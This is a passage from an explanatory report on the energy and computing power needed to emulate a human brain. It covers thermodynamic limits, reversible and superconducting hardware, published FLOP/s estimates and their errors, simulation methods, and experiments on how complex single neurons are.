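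These percentages leave out housekeeping such as replacing proteins, which takes another quarter to a half of the brain's total energy. The revised total for the cortex, including housekeeping, is 27 units of cell fuel per gram per minute, but measurements in rats range from 33 to 50, so some energy use is unaccounted for. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* says earlier budgets may have underestimated the energy used to recycle the small packets that hold neurotransmitter, which could explain some of the gap.

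William Levy and Victoria Calvert divided the cortex's energy use into computation and communication. In *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (2020), they estimated that communication uses more than 20 times as much energy as computation. The ratio is 35 in their revised version, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*. Both ratios depend on their definition of computation, which excludes some of what happens in a receiving cell. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that shortening the connections in a machine built like a brain would save more energy than improving its arithmetic.

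In all these budgets, most of the energy goes to pumping ions across membranes. A computer model has to calculate the effect of the ions but doesn't have to move them, so a simulation could use either more power than the brain or less.

### Is the brain near its thermodynamic optimum?

Estimates of how close the brain is to the physical limit differ by a factor of about a hundred million. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* puts the brain's Landauer limit at 2.37 watts and its actual power use for computing and communication at about 3 watts, an efficiency of 79%. Levy and Calvert find that a neuron's computation uses about 10^8 times more energy than the ideal.

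The disagreement is mostly about how many bits the brain erases. A limit of 2.37 watts corresponds to 8 × 10^20 erasures per second, or about nine billion per neuron. The model behind that limit assumes that each new stretch of a neuron's voltage erases a finely detailed record of the previous one. Levy and Calvert's optimisation implies an information rate of a little over seven bits per second per neuron. The lower figure is more plausible for a cell that fires a few times per second, and if it is right, the 79% figure mostly reflects the model's assumptions rather than the brain itself.

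Jacob Cannell made a more careful case for high efficiency in a 2022 online essay. A bit held by an energy barrier E flips by accident with a probability of about e^(−E/kT), so a barrier of kT ln 2 would fail half the time. Cannell argues that a reliable bit needs far more, between 0.1 and 1 electronvolt (4 to 40 kT). He then treats a wire as a chain of such bits, each about a nanometre long because that is roughly the wavelength of an electron. Sending one bit along a wire would therefore take about 10^-19 joules per nanometre, or 100 femtojoules per millimetre, which is close to what wires in real chips use.

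For the brain, Cannell multiplies this by a billion metres of nerve fibre and 10 bits per second, and gets about 1 watt. Synapses add 0.1 to 1 watt if, as he assumes, each signal needs about 100,000 charged particles to be as precise as an 8-bit number. The whole brain uses 10 to 20 watts, so Cannell concludes that it is within roughly a factor of ten of the limit for a machine of its size. If so, an equally efficient machine running 1,000 times faster would need at least 1,000 times the power, or about 10 kilowatts.

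Critics challenged the wire estimate first. Electrons in a metal behave as waves that pass through the crystal, so they don't have to be moved in nanometre steps. The energy goes mainly into charging the wire, which acts as a capacitor, and charging a capacitance C to a voltage V loses CV²/2. One critic put the capacitance of a typical chip wire at 1.3 × 10^-10 farads per metre. At 1 volt that gives 65 femtojoules per millimetre, so ordinary electronics explains why the estimate matches real chips, without any thermodynamic limit. At 0.1 volts the loss falls to 0.65 femtojoules, while Cannell's estimate falls only to about 10.

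Cannell answered that the two models agreed too closely for it to be an accident and must reflect the same physical truth. But the capacitor formula doesn't include temperature. Thermal noise on a millimetre of such wire is only about 0.2 millivolts. Chips use far higher voltages because transistors need them to switch cleanly.

Another critic pointed to network cable. Ten-gigabit Ethernet sends data both ways along 100 metres of copper using 2 to 5 watts at each end. That is 2 to 5 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, 20 to 50 times below Cannell's figure for reliable signals, even with all the electronics at both ends included. Cannell's figure therefore can't be a physical minimum, though it is a fair description of chip wires at normal voltages.

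The argument from reliability also needs correcting, because a memory can use a high energy barrier to protect a bit and still recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. In the experiments, the bead's barrier was over 8 kT and the beam's was 12.5 kT, yet slow erasure released about 0.7 kT in both. Cannell's argument is stronger for conventional circuits, since NTT's memory cell released more heat as its error rate fell.

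A third criticism is that Cannell measures how efficiently the brain performs its operations, not whether thinking requires them. This matters less for simulating a brain than for building an artificial mind in some other way, because a simulation has to reproduce what the brain does. Cannell accepts that a close emulation might take far more computing than the brain performs. So even if the brain were perfectly efficient, a digital copy might need much more than 20 watts.

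### The floor for conventional computers

Today's chips are far from any of these limits. An adder that combines two 32-bit numbers into one discards 32 bits, which must release at least 9 × 10^-20 joules at room temperature. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* gives 20 femtojoules for a real addition, about 200,000 times this minimum. Fetching the numbers from memory takes over ten billion times the minimum.

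The limit still matters for the more demanding simulations. The table gives the minimum power for the three illustrative demands used earlier, treated as FLOP/s. One column assumes that each operation erases only 32 bits, and the other assumes 10,000, which is more realistic for a conventional multiplier because its thousands of gates discard information at every stage.

| Demand (FLOP/s) | Minimum power at 32 bits erased per operation | Minimum power at 10,000 bits erased per operation |
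|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 0.09 watts | 29 watts |
| 10^22 | 920 watts | 290 kilowatts |
| 10^25 | 0.9 megawatts | 290 megawatts |

These figures assume that the simulation runs in real time, and running it faster multiplies them. If a brain model needs 10^18 FLOP/s, a perfect conventional computer could run it on about as much power as a brain uses. If it needs 10^25 FLOP/s, the same computer might need a large power station to simulate one mind, and running it 1,000 times faster would be infeasible. Thermodynamic limits could therefore make conventional computers impractical for this task if the brain needs to be modelled in fine detail.

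### Computing without erasing

Reversible computing avoids the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, by never discarding information during the calculation. Charles Bennett of IBM showed in 1973 that any computation can work this way, and he and Landauer later explained the method in "The Fundamental Physical Limits of Computation" (*Scientific American*, 1985).

The building block can be a *Fredkin gate*, which has three inputs and three outputs. The first input passes through unchanged. If it is 0, the other two do too, and if it is 1, they swap places. The outputs therefore determine the inputs. To compute "a AND b", an engineer feeds a into the first input, b into the second and a fixed 0 into the third. The third output gives the answer, and the second gives a leftover bit that isn't part of it.

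Leftover bits pile up as the calculation proceeds, and erasing them would use up all the energy the gates had saved. Bennett's solution, now known as *uncomputing*, has three steps. The computer runs the program forwards and keeps every leftover bit. It copies the answer into a blank part of its memory. Then it runs the whole program backwards, which returns each leftover bit to its fixed starting value. The machine ends up with its original input, the answer and a clean workspace. It needs energy for erasure only when somebody later clears the answer, however many steps the program took.

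Computing reversibly and then uncomputing the intermediate results takes at least twice as many steps as ordinary computation, plus enough memory to hold those results in the meantime. Bennett later showed that uncomputing in stages saves memory but takes still more steps.

A brain model has to erase some information, because a neuron's old state can't always be recovered from its new one. In a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, for example, many different voltages decay to nearly the same value. But a reversible computer could undo its intermediate calculations at every time step and erase only the old state. Erasing a 32-bit number for each of 10^14 synapses 1,000 times per second would release at least 9 milliwatts of heat. In principle, the minimum energy use therefore depends on the size of the model's state and how often it is updated, not on the arithmetic needed for each update.

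Computing without erasing information avoids the Landauer limit but still loses energy to friction, which can be reduced by going slowly. Bennett and Landauer give the example of RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies genes. Random thermal motion moves it back and forth along the DNA, with a slight forward bias. The energy it loses per step of net progress depends on the logarithm of the ratio of forward to backward steps. At a ratio of 1.1 the loss is about 0.1 kT, well under the Landauer limit, but the enzyme makes only one step of net progress for every 21 steps it takes.

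Electronic circuits can do something similar, which engineers call *adiabatic* switching. An ordinary chip connects a wire straight to its supply voltage, which loses CV²/2 however good the conductor is. If the supply voltage instead rises steadily over a time t, the current is only CV/t. Flowing through a resistance R for that time, it loses

E = (RC/t) × CV²

provided that t is much longer than RC. Doubling the time halves the loss, and the circuit can return the rest of the energy to the supply when the voltage comes down again. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* cites a test of this idea, in which researchers moved charge through a resistor without erasing known information and lost much less than kT ln 2.

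An engineer can make up for slow circuits by using more of them. Ten times as many circuits, each running at a tenth of the speed, do the same total work with a tenth of the power. But they cost ten times as much to build, take up more room and need longer wires. Transistors also leak current all the time, so below a certain speed the leakage outweighs the savings.

Extra circuits can't help where one step has to wait for another. A brain model running in real time has a fair amount of time to spare, since neighbouring neurons take about a millisecond to exchange signals and a transistor can switch in well under a nanosecond. A large speed-up reduces that spare time, so a fast mind gains less from reversible hardware than a slow one. Hanson's economy of ems relies on such hardware, so this trade-off matters for how fast the ems would run.

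### Prototypes and the cost of cooling

Working reversible hardware is still small. Vaire Computing, a start-up, builds room-temperature adiabatic circuits in ordinary silicon. In 2025 it reported that a test chip called Ice River had recovered part of the energy from its circuits. The chip uses a resonator, in which energy flows back and forth as in a pendulum. This demonstrates the principle in a technology that factories already make, but only on small test circuits, not on a processor running useful programs. To save energy overall, a full processor would have to recover more than its resonators and control circuits waste.

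Superconducting circuits have cut energy use further. They carry current without resistance and switch using Josephson junctions, which are thin barriers between two superconductors. Christopher Ayala and colleagues at Yokohama National University built a 4-bit processor called MANA from more than 20,000 of these junctions. They reported an energy of 1.4 × 10^-21 joules per junction for each operation, about half the Landauer limit at room temperature.

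That comparison makes the chip look more efficient than it is, because the limit is proportional to temperature and the chip works at 4.2 kelvin. At that temperature the limit is only 4 × 10^-23 joules, and MANA's junctions use about 35 times as much. MANA switches adiabatically, but it isn't fully reversible because its logic still discards information.

Cooling cancels much of the gain. Even a perfect refrigerator needs about 70 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4.2 kelvin to room temperature, and a common planning figure for real ones is 1,000 joules. At that rate, each junction operation takes about 1.4 × 10^-18 joules of electricity, nearly 500 times the room-temperature limit. Ayala and colleagues still estimated that, with cooling included, MANA's technology would use about 1/80 as much energy as comparable silicon.

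A saving of that size would matter for brain simulation, but it applies only to logic, and the model also needs hundreds of terabytes of memory. Superconducting memory is much less dense than silicon memory. Unless that changes, a superconducting brain simulator would have to fetch most of its data from warmer chips, and moving data already uses most of the energy.

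## Estimates of the computing power a human simulation needs

The energy a brain simulation uses depends on how many operations it performs, and published estimates of that number run from about 10^12 to 10^43 per second. Most of them come from the same multiplication. The writer counts the parts of the brain that a model has to track, decides how often the model must update each part, and guesses how much arithmetic an update takes:

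FLOP/s = parts × updates per second × operations per update

The inventor Ray Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second, and got 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. Another estimate, 10^28 per second, assumes that the brain computes with microtubules, the protein tubes that stiffen its cells, and that these switch every nanosecond. Sandberg and Bostrom list both among the earlier estimates in their 2008 roadmap. The two differ by about twelve orders of magnitude because they rest on different assumptions about which parts of the brain matter.

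Estimates of memory in the same list differ even more. The psychologist Thomas Landauer (not Rolf Landauer, known for the erasure limit) used memory experiments to estimate that people learn about 2 bits per second while awake, which adds up to 1.5 × 10^9 bits, or less than 200 megabytes. John von Neumann assumed that the brain stores every nerve impulse of a lifetime and estimated 10^20 bits. The lower figure may be a fair measure of what a person can recall, but a brain model also has to store the circuits that make recall possible.

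### The 2008 table

Sandberg and Bostrom applied the multiplication to one level of detail after another. These are their figures for a human brain running in real time:

| What the model tracks | Number of items | Updates per second | FLOP/s | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^13 connections | 10^2 | 10^15 | 50 terabytes |
| Spiking point neurons | 10^15 connections | 10^3 | 10^18 | 8 petabytes |
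| Voltages and ion channels in branched neurons | 10^16 variables | 10^4 | 10^22 | 10 petabytes |
| Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10^18 | 10^4 | 10^25 | 10^18 bytes |
| Concentrations of proteins | 10^19 | 10^4 | 10^26 | 10^19 bytes |
| States of protein complexes | 10^20 | 10^4 | 10^27 | 10^20 bytes |
| Locations of protein complexes | 10^21 | 10^6 | 10^30 | 10^21 bytes |
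| Single molecules | 10^25 | 10^15 | 10^43 | 3 × 10^26 bytes |

Zanichelli and colleagues give the range as 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, which leaves out the last row. Memory doesn't rise in proportion to arithmetic. Going from point neurons to branched ones multiplies the arithmetic by 10,000 but increases the memory by only a quarter, because the branched model does far more calculations on a similar amount of data.

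Some of the numbers are wrong. The factors in the row for point neurons (10^15 connections, 10 operations each, 1,000 times per second) multiply to 10^19, not 10^18. The list of earlier estimates also has two errors in its entry for 10^11 neurons with 10,000 compartments each, running the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, the standard description of how ion channels produce a spike. The entry gives the memory as 1.12 × 10^28 bits, but 14 one-byte numbers per compartment come to 1.12 × 10^17. Zanichelli and colleagues repeat the larger figure as the top of their range for storage. The entry's 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s also looks a thousand times too low, because it is based on 1,200 operations per compartment per second, and running those equations usually takes that many per millisecond. The corrected figure is about 10^21 FLOP/s.

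Sandberg and Bostrom call their estimates "quite debatable" but argue that precision hardly matters, since a tenfold error would shift the date of a feasible emulation by only about five years if computers kept improving at the historical rate. This argument is reasonable for errors of a factor of ten or a hundred, but it doesn't help someone who can't tell whether the right estimate is 10^18 or 10^25.

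### Carlsmith's four methods

The most thorough later attempt, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), addresses the different question of how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any mental task that a person can, given the right software. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four estimation methods. A shorter companion piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), sets out the arithmetic.

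Carlsmith explains the aim with an analogy to building a bridge. Someone planning a brick bridge can study an old bridge across the same river and learn that 100,000 bricks would be enough, but not the smallest number that would do. If the old bridge is made of steel, there is also no clear answer to how many bricks it is "equivalent" to.

The *mechanistic method* estimates the computation needed to model the brain's own processes, and Carlsmith gives it the most weight. It assumes that processes inside a cell affect behaviour only by changing the signals the cell sends to others. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith thinks an average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second, so 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses each second. At 1 to 100 operations per arriving spike, that takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Computing when each of 10^11 neurons fires adds a similar amount, at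 100 to a million FLOP/s per neuron. The top of that range would be enough to run Hodgkin–Huxley equations for a neuron without branches.

Carlsmith expects learning to fit within the same range, partly because many of its processes are slow. Other kinds of signalling, such as hormones, glial cells and local electric fields, may be important to how the brain works, but Carlsmith's best guess is that they add little to the computing power needed. They tend to be slower, rarer or less precisely targeted than spikes.

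The *functional method* takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scales up the computing power that job takes. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec estimated that detecting edges and motion as the retina does takes 10^9 calculations per second. The brain is between 1,000 and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, so his estimate implies 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the whole brain. But the retina does more than detect edges and motion. Neural networks that predict its output more fully seem to need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, and scaling those figures up in the same way gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

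Carlsmith also bases an estimate on the visual cortex. An efficient image classifier uses about 10^9 operations per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures per second, so classifying images at that rate takes about 10^10 FLOP/s. If this task uses 1% of the visual cortex's capacity, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's, and matching human performance on it would take 100 times more computing than the classifier uses, the whole brain would need 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls these inputs "very made-up", and other choices give estimates from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

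The *limit method* starts from the brain's power use of 20 watts, which could erase 7 × 10^21 bits per second at the Landauer limit. That would allow 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s if each operation erased one bit, or about 10^19 FLOP/s if each erased as many bits as the multiplier circuits in present-day chips do. Carlsmith accepts that these figures aren't strict upper bounds, but several experts were confident that the brain's real requirement is far lower.

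Carlsmith only sketches the *communication method*, which compares how much information brains and computers move. The research group AI Impacts estimated that brain signals cross 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 connections per second. Eight leading supercomputers had a fairly consistent 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each connection they could cross per second in a standard test. At that ratio, the brain would have 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

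Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed below 10%. The agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because several depend on guesses that could vary by a factor of 100. Carlsmith also warns that the experts consulted may favour low estimates.

These estimates don't establish how much computing power it would take to copy a particular brain. The functional method is of little use here, because an image classifier can label photographs about as well as a person without reproducing the wiring of that person's visual cortex. Carlsmith's reasons for thinking that less than 10^13 FLOP/s might be enough have the same weakness. An engineer building a capable machine can replace a thousand noisy neurons with one calculation that does the same job, but someone copying a person would first have to know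 that those neurons store nothing else. Only the mechanistic method counts roughly what an emulation would have to compute, and it assumes that simple models of neurons and synapses are good enough, so 10^15 FLOP/s is an optimistic figure for emulation.

### The argument for 10^21

The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers argued in 2015 that estimates like Kurzweil's were far too low. He estimated the brain's computing power at about 10^21 FLOP/s and called this a lower bound, because it ignored most of what genes and proteins do inside a neuron.

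The argument depends mainly on dendrites. In many neurons, enough charge in one dendritic branch can open voltage-sensitive channels and set off a local spike, which amplifies signals in neighbouring branches. Each branch does some processing before the cell body adds up the results, whereas Kurzweil's method treats an arriving spike as a small addition to the cell's total. Dettmers concluded that a neuron is more like a small artificial neural network, similar to the layered programs that recognise images, than like one unit of such a network.

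The biology behind Dettmers's estimate is sound, but several of the inputs are not. Dettmers assumed an average firing rate of about 200 spikes per second, while most recordings from resting human cortex show 0.5 to 4. If the computation required is proportional to the firing rate, this assumption alone makes the estimate at least 50 times too high for the cortex. Dettmers also gave the average neuron in the cerebellum 25,000 synapses. At that average, the cerebellum, which has about three-quarters of the brain's neurons, would contain some 1.6 × 10^15 synapses, 160 times the total Dettmers gave for the entire adult brain. Purkinje cells do have large synapse counts, but they are rare. Nearly all of the cerebellum's neurons are granule cells, which receive only about four inputs each.

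An artificial network may also be a wasteful way to describe a neuron. A total of 10^21 FLOP/s allows about 10^10 for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons. A five-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley model of a neuron needs about 6 million FLOP/s, roughly 2,000 times less, and can still produce local spikes in its dendrites. Carlsmith mentions a deep network trained in 2020 to imitate a single neuron, which would also imply about 10^21 FLOP/s for the whole brain. That figure reflects one method of imitating a neuron, and other methods may need less computation.

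Dettmers's total could still be about right, but for a different reason. It is close to the corrected estimate for simulating 10,000 compartments per neuron, so if faithful copies need that much anatomical detail, the total would be around 10^21. Experiments on real neurons are needed to determine whether they do.

### Two scenarios from 2025

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the computing power needed for two models whose levels of detail span much of current practice, without trying to choose the right level. The simpler model uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with fixed synapses, where each arriving spike causes a current that rises and then fades. The other uses five-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley neurons and synapses with short-term plasticity. Each spike depletes a synapse's pool of resources, which refills over time, so successive spikes in a rapid burst have less and less effect.

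The *State of Brain Emulation 2025* website (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts a human-scale simulation at about 10^19 FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025), from the same project, gives 1 to 10 million operations per second and 1 to 100 kilobytes of storage for each neuron and its synapses. For 86 billion neurons, that makes 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s and 0.1 to 9 petabytes. The two estimates of computing power differ by a factor of 10 to 100, but the memory estimates are fairly consistent.

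Both scenarios leave out long-term plasticity, so a person simulated this way could not form new memories. Adding it need not take much more computation. The usual rule adjusts a synapse according to the order in which its two neurons fire, so the program has to visit the synapse when either one fires, which roughly doubles the number of visits. Models that track the calcium inside each synapse from moment to moment would need far more computation.

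The estimates also omit neuromodulators and glial cells. Zanichelli and colleagues stress that even the more complex scenario is not an upper bound, and that realistic neurons might need hundreds of compartments. Their estimates cover only running a finished model. Fitting its parameters to brain data could also take a great deal of computing, but they found too little evidence to say how much.

Zanichelli and colleagues assume 16-bit arithmetic, which AI chips do many times faster than the 64-bit arithmetic used to rank supercomputers. An estimate and a real machine's headline speed may therefore refer to different kinds of operation.

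### Time steps and synaptic events

A large part of the disagreement comes from how the program keeps time. A *time-driven* simulation advances everything by a small fixed step, typically 0.1 milliseconds. An *event-driven* one keeps a queue of coming spikes and jumps from one to the next. Sandberg and Bostrom give formulas for the cost of one simulated second, which simplify to:

time-driven: c_U·N/dt + c_P·F·N·p

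event-driven: c_E·F·N·p

N is the number of neurons, p the number of synapses per neuron, F the firing rate and dt the time step. c_U is the computation needed to update a neuron, c_P the computation needed to deliver a spike, and c_E all the computation an event-driven program does for each arriving spike, including managing the queue. With 10,000 synapses per neuron, one spike per second and steps of 0.1 milliseconds, N/dt and F·N·p both equal 10,000 N per second. Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that time-stepped and event-driven simulations are about equally fast.

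Zanichelli and colleagues, by contrast, find that event-driven updating saves several orders of magnitude. The two results are compatible. The time-driven formula assumes that synapses do nothing until a spike arrives, so the program updates only the neurons at every step. If the program must also update a separate state for each synapse at every step, the time-driven computation gains a term proportional to N·p/dt. This term is 1/(F·dt) times the number of synaptic events, or 10,000 times at one spike per second.

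Most of that work is avoidable. Between spikes, the pool of resources in a synapse refills along a known curve. If R is the fraction available just after one spike and τ is the recovery time, then after a gap of Δt the fraction is

1 − (1 − R)·e^(−Δt/τ)

The program can calculate this once for each synapse, when the next spike arrives. Hodgkin–Huxley neurons don't allow the same shortcut, because their equations have no simple solution that gives a later state directly. A modeller would therefore update these neurons at every step and their synapses only when spikes arrive. The saving also shrinks as neurons fire faster. At 100 spikes per second it is a factor of 100 at most, and managing the queue uses up some of that.

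### A worked example for 10^14 synapses

Take 86 billion neurons and 10^14 synapses, with an average of one spike per neuron per second. Let each synaptic update cost 10 operations. With a step of 0.1 milliseconds, the synapses need

10^14 × 10,000 × 10 = 10^19 FLOP/s

Updating them only when spikes arrive reduces this to

10^14 × 1 × 10 = 10^15 FLOP/s

Neurons are extra. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron takes up to 40 operations per simulated millisecond, which comes to 3.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Five compartments at 1,200 operations per millisecond each make it 5.2 × 10^17. The totals are:

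| Type of neuron | Synapses updated every 0.1 ms | Synapses updated when spikes arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 1.0 × 10^19 FLOP/s | 4.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s |
| Five-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP/s | 5.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s |

The left-hand column matches the 10^19 on the project's website, and the bottom right figure falls within the range in Schons's guide. Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 is close to the top right figure. Much of the apparent disagreement among recent estimates may therefore come from differences in how they count computation rather than from different views of the brain.

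When the program updates every synapse at every step, the type of neuron hardly affects the total computation. When it updates synapses only in response to spikes, the more detailed neurons require over 100 times more computation than the simple ones. With the detailed neurons, this event-driven updating reduces the total by a factor of only about 20 in this example. Zanichelli and colleagues report a larger reduction for their five-compartment scenario, but a reduction that large would require more synapses per neuron or more computation per synapse than assumed here.

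If each synapse needs 18 bytes of memory (4 for its strength, 5 to identify the receiving neuron, 1 for the delay and 8 for two short-term variables), 100 trillion synapses need 1.8 petabytes. The voltages and channel states of the five-compartment neurons add only about 7 terabytes. Holding the synapses would take about 6,250 chips with 288 gigabytes each, however slowly the model ran.

A simulation that reads 18 bytes for every synaptic event has to move 1.8 petabytes per second. Reading just the two short-term variables of every synapse at every time step would require moving 8,000 petabytes per second. Updating synapses only when events occur therefore matters at least as much for data transfer as for arithmetic. In *How Much Compute is Needed to Run a Human Brain Emulation?*, Andregg (2023) treats memory, processors and the connections between chips as separate requirements, and singles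 out the connections as a major difficulty.

Some brain-sized simulations have avoided the memory problem by not storing their synapses. Carlsmith cites the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synaptic strengths in one such model, so he regenerated its anatomy at every time step. This works when a formula produces the wiring, but a simulation of a particular person would have to store that person's wiring.

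The estimate depends most on the simulation's level of detail. A model of chemical concentrations, at the roadmap's 10^25 FLOP/s, needs about two billion times as much computation as integrate-and-fire neurons with event-driven synapses. The method of updating synapses has the next largest effect, changing the computation for synapses by a factor of up to 10,000. That computation also varies by a factor of 100 between 1 and 100 operations per event, and by a factor of 40 between firing rates of 0.1 and 4 per second. The number of synapses is uncertain by a factor of ten.

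### Body, senses and surroundings

A virtual human also needs a body and an environment. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an adequate simulation, which gives the brain enough of the right input to function, from a convincing one, which a person could hardly tell from reality.

One estimate for the body starts from a model of 30 arm and shoulder muscles, built from a million small blocks of tissue, that took 240 seconds per frame on a single processor of the time. Scaling this model up to the body's roughly 600 muscles and running it in real time would take on the order of 10^14 FLOP/s. A body without soft tissue needs far less computing power. A model with 200 rigid bones and over 300 ways to move ran on an ordinary workstation before 2008.

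Sight takes the most computing power of any sense to simulate. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an estimate that rendering photorealistic images 30 times per second takes 5 × 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s. They think this is too high, because a simulated eye needs full sharpness only at the centre of its gaze. Calculating every sound wave in a room two metres on each side takes up to 1.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s, and tracing the paths of sounds would take less. Touch may need updates a thousand times per second. Balance needs almost no computing power. Smell should be fairly simple to compute, although in 2008 nobody had worked on it for virtual reality. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that all the senses together need several hundred trillion FLOP/s.

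The simulated surroundings don't have to be fully accurate. People often don't notice when an object they aren't paying attention to changes length by 20%. A convincing world may matter more for the simulated person's well-being than for making the brain model work, since a merely adequate one could feel confining.

Physics engines have improved much since the roadmap. Zanichelli and colleagues point to OpenSim, which models muscles and skeletons in detail, and MuJoCo, one of the engines borrowed from robotics. MuJoCo can simulate a jointed humanoid much faster than real time on a desktop computer because it treats the body mostly as rigid parts. Its model is therefore closer to the roadmap's low-compute skeleton than to its soft-tissue body.

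Altogether, a convincing body and world would need somewhat under 10^15 FLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom regard this as a tiny fraction of the total, which it is if the brain needs 10^18 FLOP/s or more. But if Carlsmith's 10^15 were enough for the brain, the body and world would need nearly as much computing power as the brain itself. They would also have to run at the same speed as the mind, so for a mind running 1,000 times faster than a biological one, they would need up to 10^18 FLOP/s.

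## Experiments on how much biological detail matters

Estimates of the computing power needed to model a human brain range from about 10^15 to 10^25 FLOP/s, depending mostly on how much biological detail the model needs. In experiments so far, models with simple neurons and the right wiring have predicted much of what small circuits do. Several of the clearest failures involve chemical signals that wiring diagrams leave out.

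### Copying a single neuron

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured a neuron's complexity by how large an artificial network has to be to imitate it. They started with a detailed computer model of a rat pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell type of the cortex. The model solves thousands of equations for the cell's branches and ion channels. They sent random spikes to synapses all over the model neuron's dendrites and trained networks to predict its voltage and spikes millisecond by millisecond.

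As a check, the researchers first imitated an integrate-and-fire neuron, which needed only a network with a single hidden unit. Imitating the pyramidal neuron took a network of seven layers with 128 channels each. Quanta Magazine's *How computationally complex is a single neuron* (2021) gives the later published range as five to eight layers. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, synaptic channels that pass more current when the membrane around them is already excited, so that neighbouring inputs amplify one another. A network with one hidden layer could imitate the model neuron without these receptors.

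The seven-layer network scored 0.991 for area under the curve, which is the chance that it assigns a higher spike probability to a random millisecond with a spike than to a random millisecond without one. A network with a score this high can still predict many false spikes, because real spikes are rare. In a cell that fires once per second, a false-alarm rate of 0.2% per millisecond adds about two false spikes for every real one.

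Much of the earlier network's size came from the type of network used, so the result doesn't show that every neuron needs a deep network's worth of computation. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) used the same data to model the same cell, but with a design closer to a real neuron. Its model has about 20 internal variables that fade at different rates, and a small network that combines the inputs. It matched the earlier network's accuracy with 53,000 parameters instead of about 10 million, and a version with simplified dendrites needed only 8,104. At two operations per parameter per millisecond, the simplified version reduces the total for 86 billion neurons from about 10^21 to 10^18 FLOP/s.

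The smallest version adds up the inputs on each stretch of dendrite before combining the stretches. Its success suggests that neurons do little complicated processing within a single branch. Performance fell when the team grouped inputs from different branches together, used too few internal variables or removed the nonlinear step that combines them. Modeling this cell therefore takes more than a point neuron but far fewer than thousands of equations.

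Both groups copied a computer model driven by random input, and its synapses never changed. A copy that passes this test might still fail on the patterned input of a working brain, and it can't show how a neuron learns.

### Human neurons and the gap to living tissue

Human neurons may be harder to simplify than rat neurons. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* gives an average total dendrite length of 11.6 millimetres for human pyramidal neurons in layers 2 and 3 of the cortex, about twice that of rodents. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) reviews simulations in which such a cell could produce about 25 independent local spikes in its dendrites, compared with 14 in a rat cell. Some human dendrites also respond to either of two inputs alone but not to both together, an operation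 that no single point neuron can perform.

In *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues compared the species directly by measuring how badly a network fixed at three layers copied detailed models of 12 human and 12 rat cells. Their index runs from 0, for an area under the curve of 0.999, to 1, for an area of 0.9. Human cells averaged 0.38 and rat cells 0.22, which correspond to areas of roughly 0.994 and 0.997. The network therefore fell short of a perfect score by about twice as much on the human cells.

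Dendrite area alone accounted for 74% of the variation in the index. Human NMDA receptors, which respond more steeply to voltage, also contributed, and the gap between the species shrank when the team gave every cell rat synapses. Dolan (2026), in *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power*, notes that the models omit some ion channels because nobody has measured them well enough in human dendrites. Including them could make the cells more complex. A doubling of the error gives no reason to expect that human neurons need thousands of times more computation than rat neurons, though the index doesn't measure computing power.

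All these studies treat a detailed model as the truth. In *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale*, Ghafourpour, Zhao and colleagues (2026) checked how far such models are from living cells. They used recordings from three classes of human inhibitory neurons and trained fast networks to copy detailed models of those neurons. The copies' voltages differed from the detailed models by 1.7% to 2.7%, while the detailed models differed from the recordings by 13% to 24%. The copies also ran up to 3,640 times faster than the detailed models.

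The comparison with living cells uses only one or two recordings per cell, and the team injected steady currents instead of activating thousands of synapses. Even so, the detailed models' errors were several times larger than those added by simplification. Fitting detailed models to one experiment can take hundreds of thousands of processor-hours, so it may be harder to find the right model of a neuron than to run it.

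*How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know? (2026)* argues that few biological details may constrain the brain's algorithms, because models with little biology already predict what many single neurons respond to. This would make it easier to understand how the brain works, but would help less with copying a particular person, whose memories may depend on details that don't affect the general algorithm.

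### A fruit-fly brain made of point neurons

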